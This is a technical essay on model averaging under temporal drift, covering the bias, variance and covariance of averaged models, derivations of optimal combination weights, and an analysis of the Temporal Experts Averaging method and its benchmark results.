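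Nagel recounts an exchange that shows why this distinction matters. When Buncic, another critic, averaged the forecasts from many random draws of the features before measuring performance, the advantage of larger models disappeared. Kelly and Malamud replied that an average of many small models is in effect a large model. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about nominal size, and how much either kind of model can learn in a year remains an open question.

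### Drift in models with more parameters than examples

The theory behind the virtue of complexity assumes that the relation between predictors and returns stays the same after training. Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, drop this assumption. They let the true coefficients change from $\beta$ in training to $\beta'$ in testing. For ridgeless regression with independent inputs of equal variance and no missing predictors, the expected squared error, not counting the noise in new labels, approaches

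$$\frac{\sigma^2 c}{1-c} + \lVert\beta'-\beta\rVert^2 \quad (c<1), \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{c-1} + \frac{\lVert\beta'-\beta\rVert^2}{c} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{c}\Big)\lVert\beta'\rVert^2 \quad (c>1),$$

where $c$ is the number of parameters per example and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The first term in each formula is variance. The table sets $\sigma^2$ and the squared length of both coefficient vectors to 1, so that a forecast of zero always has an error of 1.

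| Parameters per example | No change in coefficients | Correlation of 0.5 between old and new | Unrelated coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 2.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.21 |

With ten parameters per example, even a complete change of coefficients adds only 0.20 to the error. But this model is no better than a forecast of zero even without drift, so it has little accuracy to lose. The model with ten examples per parameter learns much more and is far more accurate if the coefficients stay the same, but it loses this advantage when the old and new coefficients have a correlation of 0.5.

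Investors also care about measures other than squared error, such as expected return and the Sharpe ratio. In the same theory, the expected return of a market-timing strategy is proportional to the alignment between the old and new coefficients, so the return is zero if the coefficients are unrelated. Coqueret and Laguerre find that drift lowers the Sharpe ratio more when parameters outnumber examples, especially if the signal is weak. But the Sharpe ratio still rises again as very large models get larger.

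They also repeated the stock-market experiment with 600 features and 12-month windows, and examined 15-year periods separately. With the original settings and a weak penalty on large coefficients, the strategy returned an average of 7.24% a month in 2005–2019 but only 0.52% in 1975–1989. The highest Sharpe ratio over the full sample was about 0.3, compared with 0.44 for holding the market.

The strength of the penalty mattered more than the number of features. Over the full sample, a linear model on the 15 original predictors lost 5.87% a month with a weak penalty and gained 6.40% with a strong one. A version with 600 features, and with one setting chosen from the previous 15 years, gained 6.51% with the weak penalty and 5.75% with the strong one. The additional features seem to have reduced variance, much as a stronger penalty does.

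*Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) studies how strong the penalty should be if the signal weakens after training. All the true coefficients shrink by the same factor, and the benchmark is again a forecast of zero. The additional error from this drift grows with the number of random features and falls as the penalty increases. One simulation used 500 examples and 1,000 features, and the signal had a tenth of the variance of the noise. Without drift, a penalty of 1.2 was enough to beat the zero forecast. When the signal lost about half its strength after training, the penalty had to be at least 4.

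An example with a single coefficient shows why drift calls for more shrinkage. Suppose the true value was 1 during training and is now 0.7, and its estimate has a variance of 1. Without drift, the best forecast multiplies the estimate by 0.5. With drift, that forecast has an expected squared error of $(0.5-0.7)^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.29$. Multiplying by 0.35 instead lowers the error to 0.245, half that of a zero forecast. Both forecasts use one parameter, but the better one has lower variance, which is consistent with the second hypothesis of Zaidi and colleagues.

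The signal is much weaker in real returns than in the simulation. Laguerre estimates that the signal's variance was only 0.68% of the noise variance in monthly US market returns from 1930 to 2020, so a model needs a strong penalty even without drift.

### Large pretrained networks

Kelly cites large image and language models as evidence that enormous models can predict well. But these models also train on enormous datasets, and Nagel notes that return prediction probably has far fewer examples relative to model complexity than most other uses of machine learning.

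Pretraining could reduce the variance that comes from training on a short window of recent data. A network can learn general features from a long history, and a small model that uses those features can then be trained on the recent data alone. The small model has few parameters to estimate, so it needs less data. The features can still become outdated, as the readmission results from Stanford's hospitals suggest.

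The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to the best window length. Fine-tuning the whole network on 1,000 recent examples could produce much more variance than training only its last layer on them, even though both models are the same size. Comparing the two kinds of fine-tuning at several drift rates and window lengths could show whether such networks follow the pattern in the artificial streams.

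## The error of an average of models from different periods

Someone with a trained model for each past period can combine those models instead of training a new one. The clinic's averages were the simplest case, because each model was a single number and the errors were independent. The errors of different neural networks are often correlated. People also usually average the networks' parameters instead of their predictions, so that they have only one model to run.

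### Averaging models trained on the same data

The theory behind DiWA, the order-blind average in the shuffling experiment, comes from Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their $M$ models come from separate training runs on the same pooled sources, with settings such as the learning rate drawn at random. The models are therefore identically distributed: they all have the same bias and variance, and every pair has the same covariance. If each input has only one correct label, the expected squared error of the averaged model on an input is

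$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov} + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The last term, which Ramé and colleagues call locality, is small if the models' parameters lie close together. Here $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance between the average and the model furthest from it.

Averaging does not change the bias, because every model has the same bias. It reduces the variance, but only down to the covariance between models. If the variance is 4 and the covariance is 2, the variance and covariance terms add up to 2.4 for five models, 2.1 for 20 and 2.03 for 60. Since the covariance cannot exceed the variance, the average has no more expected error than a single model, apart from the locality term.

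Ramé and colleagues measured the accuracy of averaged models on OfficeHome, a collection of pictures in four styles. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, art. A single model classified 62.9% of the pictures correctly, an average of 20 models 67.3%, and an average of 60 models 67.7%. The last 40 models added only 0.4 percentage points, as one would expect if most of the remaining error were bias and covariance.

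A second experiment supports the role of covariance. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method for finding parameters where small changes hardly affect the loss, raised the accuracy of single models slightly, to 63.5%. But it made the models' predictions more alike and lowered the accuracy of an average of 20 models to 66.7%. The gain for single models is well within the spread between repetitions, while the drop for the averages is two to three times that spread. Ramé and colleagues cite similar results from other datasets.

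Averaging models from different periods cannot correct for concept shift, because the shift adds to the bias they share. Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label, but the relation reverses in one of the three environments. When that environment was the test set, accuracy was 10.3% with ordinary training and 10.6% with an average of 20 models.

### From averaged predictions to averaged parameters

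The decomposition is exact for averaged predictions, and only the locality term comes from averaging parameters instead. To see why this term is small for similar models, let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$ be the parameters of the models, $a_i$ their weights, which add up to 1, and $\bar\theta = \sum_i a_i\theta_i$ the averaged parameters. Near $\bar\theta$, a smooth model is almost linear in its parameters, so

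$$g(x;\theta_i) = g(x;\bar\theta) + \nabla g(x;\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_i-\bar\theta) + O\big(\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2\big).$$

Multiply each side by $a_i$ and add up the results for all the models. The left side becomes the average prediction. The linear terms cancel, because $\sum_i a_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta) = \bar\theta-\bar\theta = 0$. This leaves

$$\sum_i a_i\,g(x;\theta_i) = g(x;\bar\theta) + O(\Delta^2),$$

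where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between any model and the average. The loss changes smoothly with the prediction, so it also differs by an amount of order $\Delta^2$.

The approximation can fail quickly as the models move apart, as a model with two parameters, $g(x) = uvx$, shows. If $(u,v)$ is $(1.1, 0.9)$ in one model and $(0.9, 1.1)$ in another, both predict $0.99x$. Their averaged parameters are $(1,1)$, which predict $x$, an error of $0.01x$. If the models are instead $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, both predict zero, but their averaged parameters still predict $x$. The second pair of models is ten times further from its average than the first, and the error is 100 times larger.

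Real networks have the same problem, because very different parameters can produce similar predictions. Ramé and colleagues compared both kinds of average on the OfficeHome art pictures, using 20 models. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training runs | Averaged parameters | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting point, similar settings | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different starting points for the final layer, similar settings | 65.0 | 67.5 |
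| Same starting point, very different settings | 56.6 | 64.3 |

Different starting points made the models more diverse, which improved the averaged predictions but made the model with averaged parameters worse. With very different settings, the model with averaged parameters did worse than a typical single model. The approximation is not exact even in the first row, where averaging parameters happened to do better.

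Long training also moves models apart. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained separate language models for five kinds of task, such as mathematics and programming, then averaged them. The rise in loss along the straight line between two models' parameters grew steadily with training time, though it stayed moderate even after five times the number of steps that was best for each model alone. An equal average did best with models trained for 25% to 75% of that number, and lost 14 to 23 percentage points by the end of training. Bias fell with longer training, but variance and covariance rose. Models specialised in different years may well differ less than models for different tasks, but fine-tuning each one for too long carries the same risk.

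Squared error is also a simplification, because most classifiers train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) uses a version of the decomposition for this loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y\big] = \underbrace{-\log\tilde p_y}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\Vert\,p)\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

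Here $p$ is one model's prediction, $y$ is the correct label, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The central prediction $\tilde p$ is found by averaging the logarithms of the models' probabilities, converting the averages back to probabilities, and rescaling these to add up to 1. Suppose there are two classes, and two equally likely models give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Their mean loss is 0.308. The central prediction gives the correct class a probability of 0.786. Its loss of 0.241 is the bias, and the remaining 0.067 is the variance. Averaging the parameters of nearby models should have a similar effect, because it roughly averages the scores from which a network calculates its log-probabilities. However, this bias is not a square, so the formulas below for the best weights apply only to squared error.

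### Models with different biases

Liu and colleagues extend the decomposition to temporal experts, which can each have a different bias and variance. Write $\bar g_i(x)$ for the average prediction of the expert for period $i$ over its possible training runs, and $\text{bias}_i = y - \bar g_i(x)$ for its bias on an input from the later period. Because the weights add up to 1, the bias of the weighted average is

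$$y - \sum_i a_i\,\bar g_i(x) = \sum_i a_i\big(y-\bar g_i(x)\big) = \sum_i a_i\,\text{bias}_i .$$

The random part of the average is $\sum_i a_i\,\text{dev}_i$, where $\text{dev}_i$ is the difference between one run's prediction and $\bar g_i(x)$. Squaring this sum and taking the expectation gives one variance for each expert and one covariance for each pair. With the locality term, the expected error on an input is

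$$\Big(\sum_i a_i\,\text{bias}_i\Big)^2 + \sum_i a_i^2\,\text{var}_i + \sum_{i\ne j}a_i a_j\,\text{cov}_{ij} + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

If all the experts are identically distributed and each has a weight of $1/M$, this is the formula of Ramé and colleagues. The clinic's formula is the case with no covariance or locality term. The clinic's models are means, so averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their predictions.

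When models have different biases, their average can have a higher expected squared error than the best of them. Its error is still at most the weighted average of their errors, again apart from the locality term. At the clinic, when waits rise by 2 minutes per period, the estimates from the last two periods have expected squared errors of 8 and 20. The error of their mean is 11, which is below the average of 14 but above the newest estimate's error of 8.

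### The safest weights for bias

Liu and colleagues prove one lemma about the bias term and another about the variance term, both for nonnegative weights. The bias lemma assumes that one knows how the experts rank by the typical size of their bias on later data, but not how different experts' biases are related across inputs.

Let $\sigma_i$ be the root-mean-square bias of expert $i$ over the inputs of the later period. The average product of two experts' biases can be anything from $-\sigma_i\sigma_j$ to $\sigma_i\sigma_j$. With non-negative weights $a_i$, the squared bias of the average is largest when each of these products equals $\sigma_i\sigma_j$, and it is then $(\sum_i a_i\sigma_i)^2$. The weighted average $\sum_i a_i\sigma_i$ is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest $\sigma_i$, so the safest choice is to use only the least biased expert.

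Suppose an old model has a typical bias of 3 and a new one has a typical bias of 2. The table shows the average squared bias of three combinations. Correlation here means the average product of the two biases divided by $\sigma_1\sigma_2$.

| Correlation between the biases | New model alone | Equal weights | Weight −2 on old, 3 on new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 3.25 | 72 |
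| −1 | 4 | 0.25 | 144 |

When the correlation between the models' biases is unknown, using the new model alone is the cautious choice. The lemma shows that it has the lowest worst-case error, even compared with combinations that use negative weights. But averaging reduces the biases if they are unrelated, and almost removes them if they point in opposite directions.

When drift is gradual, one usually knows something about how the models' biases are related. If waits at the clinic rise steadily, every past model predicts waits that are too short, and the biases have a correlation of 1. Biases with the same sign cannot cancel under non-negative weights, because their weighted average lies between the smallest and the largest. Gradual drift therefore usually produces the lemma's worst case for averaging. This is also the best case for extrapolation, which removes the bias completely in the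 first row of the table.

### The safest weights for variance

The variance lemma assumes that all $S$ experts have the same variance, so the variance term is proportional to $\sum_i a_i^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $1 = (\sum_i a_i)^2 \le S\sum_i a_i^2$, so $\sum_i a_i^2$ is at least $1/S$, with equality only when all the weights are equal. Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing the weights requires a trade-off between bias and variance, since concentrating the weight on the best expert reduces bias while spreading it evenly reduces variance.

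The equal-variance assumption is hard to reconcile with the paper's own remark that variances may differ between periods. If the errors are independent but the variances differ, the weights that minimize the variance of the average are proportional to $1/\text{var}_i$. In the rough calculation for the uneven FMoW years, the variances were 4 for 2012, 28.5 for 2013 and 17.7 for 2014. Equal weights give the average a variance of 5.6, which is higher than that of the 2012 model alone. Inverse-variance weights of 0.73, 0.10 and 0.17 reduce it to 2.9.

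Variances can differ even when every period has the same amount of data. Ramé and colleagues show this for very wide networks, holding the training data and the initial parameters fixed. If there is a single training example and every input has a similarity of 1 with itself, the variance on a new input is $1-k^2$, where $k$ is its similarity to the training example. The variance is 0.19 when $k$ is 0.9 and 0.75 when $k$ is 0.5. When inputs drift steadily, data from older periods is less similar to future data, so older experts should have higher variance as well as more bias. Newer experts then have less of both, and the two lemmas conflict less than they seem to. It is unclear how far this applies to the experts of Liu and colleagues, because those experts all start from a model trained on every period.

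That common start also makes the experts' errors correlated, and the variance lemma leaves out covariance. Equal variances alone do not make equal weights best. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that if all forecasts perform equally well on average, the best weights maximise the expected disagreement between them.

Suppose three successive experts each have a variance of 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours and 0.64 between the first and last. The middle expert adds little that the others lack, so its best weight is only 0.09, and the other two get 0.45 each. These weights give a variance of 3.27, only slightly below the 3.32 from equal weights. In this example, the lemma's weights are therefore close to optimal in terms of variance, but the lemma greatly overestimates the gain from averaging. With independent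 errors, averaging would have cut the variance from 4 to 1.33.

### The best weight for two models

With two models, one can find the best compromise between bias and variance exactly. Let the old model have bias $b_1$ and weight $a$, and the new model bias $b_2$ and weight $1-a$. Write $d = b_1-b_2$ for the extra bias of the old model. If the errors are independent and we leave out the locality term, the expected error is

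$$(b_2+ad)^2 + a^2\,\text{var}_1 + (1-a)^2\,\text{var}_2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$a = \frac{\text{var}_2 - b_2 d}{d^2+\text{var}_1+\text{var}_2}.$$

Moving a little weight to the old model reduces error in proportion to $\text{var}_2$, the variance of the new model, and adds error in proportion to $b_2d$. The old model should therefore have a positive weight if $b_2d$ is less than $\text{var}_2$. The old model's variance affects the size of the weight but not its sign, so even a very noisy old model can reduce the error slightly.

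Suppose the clinic has only the estimates from periods 4 and 5, each with a variance of 4, and waits rise by $v$ minutes per period. For a target in period 6, $b_2 = d = v$, so the best weight on the old estimate is $(4-v^2)/(8+v^2)$. The last column of the table is for extending the line through the two estimates to period 6, which puts a weight of −1 on the old estimate and 2 on the new one.

| Speed $v$ | Best weight on old | Error | Newest alone | Equal weights | Line extended |
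|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 11.53 | 13 | 22.25 | 20 |
| 10 | −0.89 | 18.67 | 104 | 227 | 20 |

As drift speeds up, the best choice changes from averaging to the newest model alone, and then to extrapolation. When waits rise by 3 minutes per period, the best extrapolation goes less than a third as far beyond the newest estimate as the full line does. The full line removes all the bias, but its variance is 20 with only two estimates, compared with 4.4 with five. With two estimates, the full line has a lower error than the newest estimate only when waits rise by more than 4 minutes per period.

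A more distant target also favours extrapolation. If waits rise by 1 minute per period and the target is $h$ periods after the newest data, then $b_2 = h$ while $d$ is still 1. The best weight on the old estimate is $(4-h)/9$, which is positive when $h$ is below 4, zero when $h$ is 4 and negative when $h$ is above 4.

The difference $d$ is the new model's average prediction minus the old model's, so one can estimate it without later data. But $b_2$ depends on the later target, and the clinic's records cannot show whether the trend will continue. When $d$ is 3, the best weight is −0.29 if the trend continues ($b_2 = 3$) and 0.24 if it stops ($b_2 = 0$).

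An average helps most when the biases have opposite signs, for example because a trend has reversed. If the old model has a bias of 1 and the new one has a bias of −2, their errors are 5 and 8. The best weight on the old model is 0.59, which gives the combination an error of 2.1.

### When the errors are correlated

If the random errors of the two models have covariance $c$, the best weight on the old one becomes

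$$a = \frac{\text{var}_2 - c - b_2 d}{d^2+\text{var}_1+\text{var}_2-2c}.$$

A positive covariance makes the old model less useful for averaging, because its errors are more likely to be in the same direction as the new model's. The next table repeats the clinic example with correlated errors. Each entry gives the best weight on the old estimate, followed by the error in brackets.

| Speed $v$ | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
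|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 (4.00) | 0.20 (4.80) | −0.33 (4.80) |
| 2 | 0 (8.00) | −0.25 (7.50) | −0.75 (5.30) |
| 3 | −0.29 (11.53) | −0.54 (9.23) | −0.88 (5.45) |

The more correlated two models' errors are, the less averaging the models reduces variance and the less extrapolating from them increases it. Any weights that add up to 1 leave the error that both models share unchanged, so averaging reduces only the part that differs between them, and extrapolation amplifies only that part. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowers the variance of the fully extended line from 20 to 5.6.

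This matters for temporal experts fine-tuned from a common model, since they probably share much of their random error. Averaging them should reduce variance less than the lemma suggests. A steady trend might justify negative weights, which Liu and colleagues rule out, but negative weights also make the approximation behind parameter averaging less accurate. Although the linear terms still cancel, the combined model lies outside the range of the past models, so it is farther from them and the remaining errors are larger.

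Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, prove a related result for two language models that check whether an answer meets a criterion. One model learned from single answers and the other from pairs, and the combined model judges single answers. The first model is therefore unbiased, which corresponds to $b_2 = 0$. With equal variances, the best weight on the other model is then positive unless there is no random error or the correlation is 1. When the newest model is already out of date, a positive weight on the older model is not guaranteed.

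In the experiments, averaging did worse than the first model alone on four of six criteria, even with the best weight tested for each. In theory, a small enough weight on the second model should not hurt. Perhaps all the tested weights were too large, since the models learned from closely related data and probably had highly correlated errors. Or perhaps the locality term was not negligible.

Negative weights can be best even without drift. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) discusses two unbiased measurements of the same quantity. The less precise one has a weight of zero when their correlation equals the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, and a negative weight when the correlation is higher. If an old model's standard deviation is 4 and a new one's is 2, the old model's weight is negative when their correlation is above 0.5.

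For any number of models, let $Q$ be the matrix with entries $Q_{ij} = b_ib_j + \text{cov}_{ij}$, where $\text{cov}_{ii}$ is the variance of model $i$. The best weights are

$$a = \frac{Q^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top Q^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Without the biases, these are the classical weights for combining economic forecasts, as *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) presents them. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Bates and Granger proposed them in 1969 for pairs of forecasts, and Newbold and Granger extended them to larger numbers in 1974. That work assumes unbiased forecasts, so drift adds the products $b_ib_j$.

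In practice, equal weights are often hard to beat, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. One likely reason is that the calculated weights depend on covariances that are difficult to estimate from a short history. In the two-model example, suppose waits rise by 1 minute per period and someone assumes a correlation of 0.9 when the errors are independent. The resulting weight of −0.33 gives an error of 8, twice the lowest possible error of 4. Assuming independence when the correlation is 0.9 gives an error of 5.6 instead of 4.8.

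This asymmetry supports the non-negative weights that Liu and colleagues use. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that, for unbiased forecasts, ruling out negative weights has the same effect as reducing some of the estimated covariances. The restriction therefore limits the error from overestimating a correlation, but it also rules out the best combination when drift is fast and steady.

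## Temporal Experts Averaging and its results

The best weights for an average depend on each past model's error on later data, which nobody can measure in advance. Temporal Experts Averaging (TEA) instead sets the weights using the distance from each past model, called a temporal expert, to a rough forecast of a later model's parameters. Liu and colleagues also ran TEA with the periods shuffled.

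### From a base model to a weighted average

TEA has five steps:

1. Train a base model with ERM on the pooled data from all $S$ periods.
2. Fine-tune the base model on the newest period to get expert $S$. Then fine-tune expert $S$ on period $S-1$ to get expert $S-1$, and continue back to period 1. A penalty known as Synaptic Intelligence discourages changes to parameters that were important in earlier training. Each expert is the average of five snapshots from its fine-tuning.
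3. Subtract the base model's parameters from those of each expert. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, then reduces each difference to at most ten coordinates.
4. Forecast each coordinate for the later period with ARIMA, a standard time-series model. The version in TEA predicts the next change in a series from the last change and the last forecast error.
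5. Measure the distance $d_i$ from each expert to the forecast, and average the experts' parameters with weights that fall with this distance.

Fine-tuning on separate periods makes the experts' errors less alike, which lowers their covariance. The penalty keeps the experts' parameters close, so averaging the parameters gives almost the same result as averaging the predictions.

Temporal Experts Averaging fine-tunes its experts in sequence from the newest period to the oldest, because each expert is influenced by the periods used earlier in the sequence. Training the newest expert first avoids this influence, apart from what the base model learned. When the order was oldest to newest, average accuracy on later periods fell from 95.95% to 95.46% on Yearbook and from 62.45% to 61.31% on FMoW.

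The forecasts rely on very short series, from 4 periods for HuffPost to 16 for Yearbook. On HuffPost, ARIMA has to estimate two coefficients from three changes. However, the forecast only determines the weights used to average past experts, so even a bad forecast can't extrapolate beyond them.

### How sharply to favour the closest experts

The weight of expert $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{(d_{\max}-d_i)^r}{\sum_j (d_{\max}-d_j)^r},$$

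where $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance and $r$ is a setting for sharpness. The farthest expert always gets a weight of zero. When $r$ is close to zero, the others get nearly equal weights, which keeps variance low. As $r$ grows, the weight moves to the closest expert, which reduces bias if that expert is also the least biased.

To see the effect in the clinic example, suppose the distances of the five estimates are 1 to 5, from newest to oldest, and the target is again period 6.

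| Sharpness | Weights, newest to oldest | Squared bias | Variance | Error, $v=0.25$ | Error, $v=1$ | Error, $v=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r=0.5$ | 0.33, 0.28, 0.23, 0.16, 0 | $4.97v^2$ | 1.06 | 1.37 | 6.03 | 20.95 |
| $r=1$ | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0 | $4v^2$ | 1.20 | 1.45 | 5.20 | 17.20 |
| $r=5$ | 0.79, 0.19, 0.02, 0.00, 0 | $1.53v^2$ | 2.62 | 2.72 | 4.16 | 8.76 |
| Newest only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | $v^2$ | 4 | 4.06 | 5 | 8 |

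At $v = 1$, the weights with $r = 5$ do slightly better than the mean of the last two estimates, which had an error of 4.25. The table assumes independent errors, but the errors of temporal experts are probably not independent.

The weights do not depend on the speed of drift. They stay the same if all the distances double, or if every distance grows by the same amount, as it would for a more distant target on a straight path. Practitioners therefore have to choose $r$ to suit the drift before seeing any later data. The same $r$ also has different effects on different datasets. With evenly spaced experts and $r = 5$, the newest expert gets 88% of the weight if there are 4 periods but only 33% if there are 16.

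Liu and colleagues set $r$ to 5 on Yearbook, Rotated MNIST, HuffPost and arXiv, 1 on FMoW and 0.5 on both versions of CLEAR. These choices fit the theory fairly well. Accuracy on CLEAR hardly changes over time, and the newest FMoW years have few images. Both are reasons to spread the weight.

### Accuracy and cost

Liu and colleagues compared TEA with nine other methods, including ERM. The table shows average accuracy on later periods, in per cent.

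| Test set | ERM | Best of the nine other methods | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 88.46 | 96.37 (gradient interpolation) | 95.95 |
| Rotated MNIST | 92.14 | 94.51 (SWAD) | 94.47 |
| FMoW | 59.76 | 60.77 (DiWA) | 62.45 |
| CLEAR | 81.20 | 81.20 (ERM) | 83.16 |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.19 | 64.71 (DiWA) | 66.96 |
| HuffPost | 71.50 | 71.59 (SWAD) | 72.12 |
| arXiv | 52.38 | 52.96 (SWAD) | 55.23 |
| Average | 72.66 | | 75.76 |

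TEA came first on five of the seven test sets. On Yearbook it lost to gradient interpolation, which trains a model to stay accurate when extrapolated a short way in time. On Rotated MNIST it appears to lose narrowly to SWAD, which averages parameters from many steps of a single training run. But SWAD's published scores for the next angle, the average and the worst angle imply an accuracy of 100.7% on the remaining angle, so at least one of those three scores must be wrong.

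Yearbook accounts for about a third of TEA's average gain over ERM, and ERM is a weak baseline on that dataset. Ordinary training on each period in turn, from oldest to newest, scored 94.72% on Yearbook. Replacing ERM's Yearbook score with that one would shrink TEA's average lead from 3.1 percentage points to 2.2. DiWA's seven scores average 74.05%, not the 74.77% given in the paper, so TEA leads DiWA by 1.7 points instead of 1.0.

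TEA's gain over ERM does not always grow with time. On Rotated MNIST, TEA beat ERM by 0.5 points on the next angle and by 4.9 points on the worst angle. On FMoW, it was ahead by 3.2 points in the next year and 2.6 in the worst year, so its accuracy fell about as steeply as ERM's.

Liu and colleagues report that TEA takes 1.33 times as long to train as ERM, averaged over seven test sets. Yearbook and Rotated MNIST raise this average, because training time on each rose from about one minute to about two. On the other five test sets, TEA took only 3% to 10% longer. The increase is small because fine-tuning replaces part of the ordinary training. On FMoW, for example, ERM makes 25 passes through the data, while TEA makes 20 for the base model and 5 for the experts.

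Liu and colleagues also tested a version for data that arrive one period at a time. It trains the base model on each period in turn and stores 10% of the data to fine-tune the experts. This version had an average accuracy of 72.45%, compared with 71.81% for EvoS, an earlier method designed for this setting, but came first only on HuffPost and arXiv. With only 1% of the data stored, it scored 92.78% on Yearbook, below ordinary sequential training. Each expert then trains on about 8 to 24 portraits, so the experts probably have very high variance.

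The choice between pooled and sequential training can matter more than the averaging. On FMoW, pooled training scored 59.76% and sequential training 53.99%, a gap about twice TEA's gain over ERM. On Yearbook, sequential training was 6.3 points better. These results are consistent with FMoW errors coming mainly from variance, because recent years have small samples, and Yearbook errors coming mainly from outdated data.

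### The ablations as tests of the theory

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. The next table shows the accuracy of individual experts and of two weighted averages. The figures for a random expert are means over randomly drawn experts.

| Test set | Random expert | Last expert | Equal weights | Full TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 87.46 | 95.42 | 95.41 | 95.95 |
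| Rotated MNIST | 82.29 | 92.17 | 92.64 | 94.47 |
| FMoW | 59.37 | 60.49 | 60.54 | 62.45 |
| CLEAR | 81.63 | 81.53 | 82.12 | 83.16 |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.26 | 63.16 | 66.32 | 66.96 |
| HuffPost | 71.34 | 71.33 | 71.43 | 72.12 |
| arXiv | 52.05 | 54.57 | 53.79 | 55.23 |
| Average | 71.06 | 74.10 | 74.61 | 75.76 |

If newer experts have less bias on later data, the last expert should beat one chosen at random. It clearly does on Yearbook, Rotated MNIST, FMoW and arXiv. On HuffPost and both versions of CLEAR, the two are within 0.1 points of each other, so these datasets give little sign that the last expert is less biased.

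Averaging should then help most where the experts are about equally good. CLEAR-100 fits this prediction, since equal weights beat the last expert by 3.2 points. This gain accounts for most of the difference between their overall averages, 74.61% and 74.10%. HuffPost fits less well, with a gain of only 0.1 points.

On arXiv, the last expert beats equal weighting by 0.8 points. The newest arXiv period has many training titles, so its expert probably has low variance and gains little from averaging with older ones. Full TEA still beats the last expert by 0.7 points, which suggests that a small weight on older experts helps.

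Reversing the weights, so that the experts farthest from the forecast get the most weight, lowered the overall average to 70.05%, below ERM. This confirms that the direction of time matters, but any method that favours recent periods would probably do badly with its weights reversed. Liu and colleagues do not report a harder test, which would replace the forecast with weights that simply fall with age. Each expert starts from its neighbour in time, so neighbours would have similar parameters even without drift. A forecast that continues the sequence is therefore likely to be close to the newest expert anyway, and PCA and ARIMA may add little.

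Another variant replaces the temporal experts with snapshots from the end of ordinary pooled training, and a small network learns from dated examples how to weight them. This variant averaged 74.67% overall. On CLEAR and CLEAR-100 it scored 83.07% and 66.85%, within about 0.1 points of full TEA, so the gain on those two test sets hardly depends on training separate experts for each period.

The oldest experts also contribute little on FMoW. Accuracy was 62.26% with experts for only the most recent three-quarters of the periods, compared with 62.45% with experts for all periods.

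These results agree with much of the theory, but Liu and colleagues did not measure bias and variance separately. On CLEAR-100, for example, equal weighting may have done better because it reduced variance or because the experts' biases partly cancelled out. Repeating the training, including the base model's, could separate the two explanations. Repeating only the fine-tuning would miss the random error that all the experts inherit from the base model. Comparing TEA with an average of the same experts' predictions would show how much averaging parameters instead changes accuracy.

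### TEA on larger pretrained models

*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* compares TEA with other methods on pretrained networks with 66 million to 8 billion parameters. All the methods train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of additional parameters, and leave the original network unchanged. TEA did better than ERM in 7 of the 15 settings, worse in 5 and the same in 3. On arXiv, TEA had a lower error rate than ERM with all three language models, for example 51.1% against 53.2% with Qwen3. On Yearbook, it had a higher error rate with both image models (14.4% against 13.8% with one, and 13.8% against 12.5% with the other).

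The Yearbook test was harder than the original because training ended in 1969 instead of 1993 and testing covered the next 44 years instead of 20. The adapters may also make parameter averaging less accurate. A LoRA update is the product of two matrices, and averaging each matrix separately does not give the average of the products, just as with $u$ and $v$ in the model $uvx$.

### Weighting by accuracy on the newest data

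Researchers were combining models from successive periods long before TEA. In 2003, Wang, Fan and colleagues, in *Mining Concept-Drifting Data Streams using Ensemble Classifiers*, divided a stream of data into equal chunks and trained one classifier on each. They averaged the classifiers' predicted probabilities, with the weights

$$w_i = \text{MSE}_r - \text{MSE}_i .$$

Here $\text{MSE}_i$ is the average of $(1-p)^2$ on the newest chunk, where $p$ is the probability that classifier $i$ gives to the correct class. $\text{MSE}_r$ is the same error for random guessing, which is 0.25 for two equally common classes. Classifiers with errors of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 would therefore get 60%, 40% and none of the total weight. The newest classifier was trained on the newest chunk, so its error comes from cross-validation.

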